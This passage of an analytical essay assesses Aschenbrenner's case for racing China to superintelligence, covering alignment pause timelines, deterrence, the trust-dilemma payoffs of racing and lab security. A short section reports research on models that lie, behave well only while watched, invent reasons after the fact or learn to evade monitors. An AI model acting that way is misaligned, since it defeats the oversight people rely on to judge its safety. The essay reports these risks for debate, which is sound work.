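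Aschenbrenner argues that states would neither agree to a halt nor keep to one. In his view, governments that feared superintelligence would also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to resume development in secret and would fear that its rivals were doing the same. Advocates of a halt consider his plan unworkable too. Mowshowitz observes that if both sides are right and no third option exists, everyone probably dies whichever plan governments try.

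### What six months would buy

Suppose the United States leads by six months and spends all of it on alignment. Whether that is enough depends on how much work remains and how much AI speeds it up. Suppose an easy version of the problem needs five years of work at a human pace, the horizon Aschenbrenner used in 2023 to judge research plans, and a hard version needs 50 years, the shorter of Bensinger's two periods. The speed-up could be tenfold, which Aschenbrenner assumes for AI research during the intelligence explosion, or twofold, which is close to METR's estimate of how much faster capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving by October 2026.

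| Work remaining at a human pace | Pause needed at tenfold speed | Pause needed at twofold speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (easy) | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 50 years (hard) | 5 years | 25 years |

Six months is just enough if alignment is easy and AI speeds up the work tenfold, and far too little otherwise. Even the two-year lead Aschenbrenner hopes for would be six months too short if alignment were easy but AI only doubled the speed of the work. The plan therefore depends as much on how well AI can automate alignment research as on how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that alignment might be harder to automate than capabilities because it has fewer clear measures of success.

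If alignment would take 50 years of research at normal speed, a six-month pause with research running ten times faster completes only five of them. The leader must then keep waiting while its rival catches up, or go ahead without a solution and hope for the best. If alignment is easy, the pause is long enough but uses up the whole lead, so those six months cannot also provide the military advantage and bargaining power that Aschenbrenner wants from being ahead.

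Measuring the time available in years of work is crude, since adding researchers does not help with some problems, and Mowshowitz is deeply sceptical that automated researchers would let a lab skip the hard parts. Racing to gain a lead may also reduce the time available. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that racing would undermine the prospects of technical safety research. A race that brings superintelligence forward by a year to gain six months at the end leaves less time overall, and is worthwhile only if time near the end is much more valuable than time before it.

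### Whether developers can tell when to proceed

Dubach concludes that research on deceptive behaviour in AI weakens the essay's optimism about safety. Aschenbrenner had already warned that models might learn to lie and to behave well only while people were watching. That behaviour matters less to his plan than whether developers can measure alignment well enough to know when to proceed.

AI companies cannot yet rule out misalignment with the confidence Aschenbrenner asks for. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from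 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities will not keep the risk low through an intelligence explosion.

Reading a model's reasoning could help, and Aschenbrenner thought the field badly underrated this approach. But the written reasoning has to match what the model is doing, and he cited experiments in which models made up their reasons afterwards. He also warned developers not to train models against the tools used to monitor them, because the models might learn to evade those tools.

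The closest evidence on the second stage, in which AI does the alignment research, is METR's estimate that the pace of progress had almost doubled by October 2026. That estimate covers only well-defined tasks, so it may overstate how much AI speeds up alignment work. If AI speeds up that work less than twofold, even the easy version of the problem needs a pause of more than two and a half years. Mistakes would also do more harm than in most research, because a lab might rely on a false result when deciding whether the next system is safe to build.

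## The race with China and the government project

Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China, partly to have more time for alignment. He makes the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay's chapter on geopolitics, which starts from the claim that superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years, and that a country a couple of years ahead could destroy its rival's forces without heavy losses.

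China's labs trailed America's in 2024, but Aschenbrenner expects a huge effort once the country's leaders understand what is at stake. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thinks China could therefore build larger clusters than America, and could steal the algorithms to run on them.

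Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that cheated would gain so much. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have overwhelmed the other side. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, since the first country to rebuild a few would dominate. He thinks a halt to AI would be unstable in the same way. Instead, he wants America and its allies to have a lead of about two years. Once it is clear that America will win, America would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation.

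### The forecast and the advice

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive. He expects alarm in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and a government project between late 2026 and 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compares this to March 2020, when a government that had ignored Covid shut down the country and committed more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. He leaves the legal form open, and the labs might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Dubach therefore overstates the proposal in calling it the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

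Aschenbrenner advises the government to start the project early, secure the labs, bring in allies such as Britain and Japan, and have the Senate confirm the key officials. He argues that leaving superintelligence to a private company would be more radical than a government project, because it would give a chief executive something like a nuclear arsenal. A reader can accept his forecast and still think the government project would be a disaster.

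David Manheim thought the geopolitics was the least well supported part of the essay. He wrote that Aschenbrenner hedges about technology and timelines but describes only one scenario for what governments will do. In that scenario, officials are alert enough to see AGI as a decisive weapon and take over the labs, but never conclude that they would lose control of it. Aschenbrenner partly answers this with his argument against a halt, which is that fear of falling behind would outweigh caution.

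### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive advantage is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology lost 292 people while killing 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi soldiers. If AI made weapons research ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage. But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, so he also has to claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He imagines sensors that find its submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage its launchers, and missile defences that stop any remaining missiles.

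Sam Harsimony, an early critic, called disabling nuclear weapons in time a pipe dream. He also expected rivals to catch up quickly, and thought a few years was too little time to build the hardware for a large military edge. Another reader doubted that the small drones Aschenbrenner described could carry enough battery power to be useful. Mowshowitz sided with Aschenbrenner. He expected the leader's advantage to grow unless somebody stole the model weights, and thought a true superintelligence would find a way around nuclear weapons without much new hardware, though he could not say exactly how.

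Specialists disagree too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. The attacker has to succeed almost completely, because a handful of surviving missiles can destroy several cities. The leading state might be able to disarm its rival but never trust that ability enough to use it. Even an imaginary advantage is dangerous, though, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a state that fears a first strike may be quick to fire in a crisis.

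### Describing a race and starting one

Gideon Futerman objected in 2024 that the essay helps create the race Aschenbrenner claims to describe. He drew on securitisation theory, which puts great weight on whose survival is said to be at stake. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers had handled dangers to all of humanity, such as nuclear weapons and global warming, and found that they tended to fail when they put national survival first. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity".

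The word counts show what the essay emphasises but are weak evidence of its influence. Futerman makes a stronger argument about how a government would act once it decided that its survival depended on winning. Aschenbrenner assumes that America would then slow down and use part of its lead to work on safety. Futerman expects officials who held that belief to keep racing, as the Manhattan Project did after the German bomb effort had failed. He adds that if AGI costs as much as Aschenbrenner estimates, perhaps only a frightened state would pay for it, in which case raising the alarm would bring the danger closer.

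Still, governments would have reasons to compete even without the essay. Sears's cases also include some successes, such as the protection of the ozone layer and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The cases support Futerman's claim that framing matters, but they cannot show how much it matters when the military stakes are as high as Aschenbrenner believes.

Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner gave up on cooperation too early because he relied on causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects, taking the other side's choice as fixed. Functional decision theory instead evaluates decision procedures by their results, accounting for the possibility that others are using or predicting the same one. If racing is the better choice whatever China does, a causal reasoner races. A functional reasoner notices that a rival who thinks the same way will race too, and that both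 would do better by holding back. This reasoning supports cooperation only if the two governments reason alike and know it, which is a strong assumption.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Futerman later made a case for cooperation that does not need an unusual decision theory. They accept the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument, and argue that racing is self-defeating under them. These assumptions are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, and that states understand this and care most about survival. The advantage must come from a sudden jump, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it must be large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence.

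If an American project is about to end China's ability to retaliate, China has a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. America could avoid this risk if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing. The project would also be too big to hide. China might hold off if it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. China would also have less reason to attack if it could steal the results, but then America would gain no lead.

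Aschenbrenner grants much of this. He writes that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a desperate attack. But he would make the offer once America was clearly going to win, which is also when China would have the most to gain from attacking. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

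Winning without a war brings other dangers. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be catastrophic, and the sudden jump that makes it decisive leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system obeys, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of America as well as China. Aschenbrenner trusts the courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders to prevent this, as they have restrained a military that could already seize power. But the officers' refusal matters because a government needs people to carry out its orders, and he warns in the same essay that a dictator with robot soldiers would no longer need to fear a coup.

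Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. These are the paper's illustrative payoffs, with America's first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
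| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The paper prints the two unequal pairs in the opposite order, which on the usual reading contradicts its text.) If *p* is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* to America and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). America should hold back if *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%), so even quite poor verification would be enough.

The threshold is this low because the table scores being overtaken as only slightly worse than a mutual race. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be far worse. If it scores −50 instead of 0, *p* has to exceed 86%. In another of the paper's examples, America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China builds it if America doesn't, and it counts the two outcomes as equally bad. America therefore builds and, leaving aside the other dangers, would hold back only if an agreement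 cut the chance of China building it to below 10%. A government that expected to win safely would prefer winning to mutual restraint, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The case for cooperation thus depends on leaders believing that racing is dangerous, as well as on inspectors.

Inspection looks feasible for now, because training a superintelligence would take enormous data centres that satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman concede that it would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed less computing power. If algorithms improve at the rate Aschenbrenner projects, a cluster a hundredth of the size would do the same work after four years. An agreement that relies on spotting large clusters may therefore work for years, but not indefinitely.

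*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power stands ready to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, by cyberattack or, if that fails, by striking data centres. Katzke and Futerman fear such an attack, but here the threat of one is meant to discourage states from racing. This works only if states can detect a dangerous project in time and stop it. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether sabotage would work.

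### Security at the labs

Critics of the race mostly accept what Aschenbrenner wrote about security. In *Lock Down the Labs* he noted that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best defended lab, put itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance against the most capable states. He thought someone could pass on the key algorithmic secrets in a short conversation, and that those secrets might be worth a cluster ten times larger. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* uses a different scale, on which most labs are at level 2 or 3 and need level 5 to resist top state attackers. Reaching level 5 could take five years of research. After the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025, War on the Rocks still described the most advanced American AI research as "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage".

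Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can provide that level of security. He cites an expert who estimated that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights if it made doing so its top priority. But a government project would have some of the same weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that building with parts from existing supply chains could put Chinese backdoors inside the data centres, and that moving those supply chains to America would take years. Countries that agreed to hold back would also need good security, because anyone who stole a model could skip the training run that inspectors were watching for.

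### China since 2024

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 with no publicly known theft of this kind. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted in January 2026 of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips, but that theft predates the essay. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence against his prediction, since a successful spy would leave no public trace.

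Chinese labs came close to the frontier. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1. Dubach attributes this to published papers and reverse engineering, and concludes that Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the methods would spread but was wrong about how. OpenAI has also alleged distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Moving researchers into a secure building would not prevent reverse engineering or distillation.

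In June 2026, the *Two-Year Scorecard* put the best Chinese models three to six months behind the frontier, and therefore marked the forecast that open models would fade as wrong. One reader replied that the Chinese models were still too far behind to make a race less urgent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as the essay projects, a lead of three to six months amounts to about two to three times as much effective compute. Aschenbrenner had hoped for an advantage equivalent to 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. The gap is also much shorter than the two-year lead he wants, and not much longer than the two-month lead at which he expects America to race without restraint.

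America also seems to be investing far more in AI than China. One reader of Jamie Harris's audit, *How did Leo do* (2026), had the impression that funding for Chinese AI was tiny by comparison, but did not have full figures. Another reader thought China was still years from producing a capable chip. Aschenbrenner had expected power to be a tighter limit than chips, which would favour China, but he called the number of chips China could make a critical open question.

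It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and quote a researcher who attributes the claim that it is almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Readers of *How did Leo do* raised the same issue, and Harris responded by adding a section on the two countries. One reader noted that China had discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 chips while building up Huawei, which is an odd choice for a government trying to reach AGI quickly. Aschenbrenner could reply that he expected China to mobilise only once it was obvious that AGI was near.

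### The Project since 2024

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A year later, President Trump's Genesis Mission order used similar language, but it directed the Energy Department's laboratories to use AI for science. Dubach found that by May 2026 the AI labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The closest match to the government project Aschenbrenner predicted was defence contracting. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and its model Claude was the first to be approved for classified networks.

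Export policy moved away from the essay's advice. As Dubach recounts, the administration scrapped a broad rule on AI chip exports in May 2025. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 officials replaced a presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The administration also approved 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although Aschenbrenner had warned against building clusters in dictatorships that offer easy money.

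In June 2026, the *Scorecard* found that national-security involvement in AI was growing, but there was still no government project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had complained that hardly anyone was working out how The Project should be organised. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) later proposed seven such features, while development was still mostly private.

Dubach considers the political forecasts mostly unfulfilled or reversed, but calls this verdict provisional. The *Scorecard* grades the government project as open and the decisive advantage as too early to judge. The window for The Project runs from late 2026 to the end of 2028, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030. Because he allows The Project to take many legal forms, a supporter could count a few large defence contracts as fulfilling the forecast. A merger of the leading labs or an appropriation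 in the trillions would be much harder to dispute.
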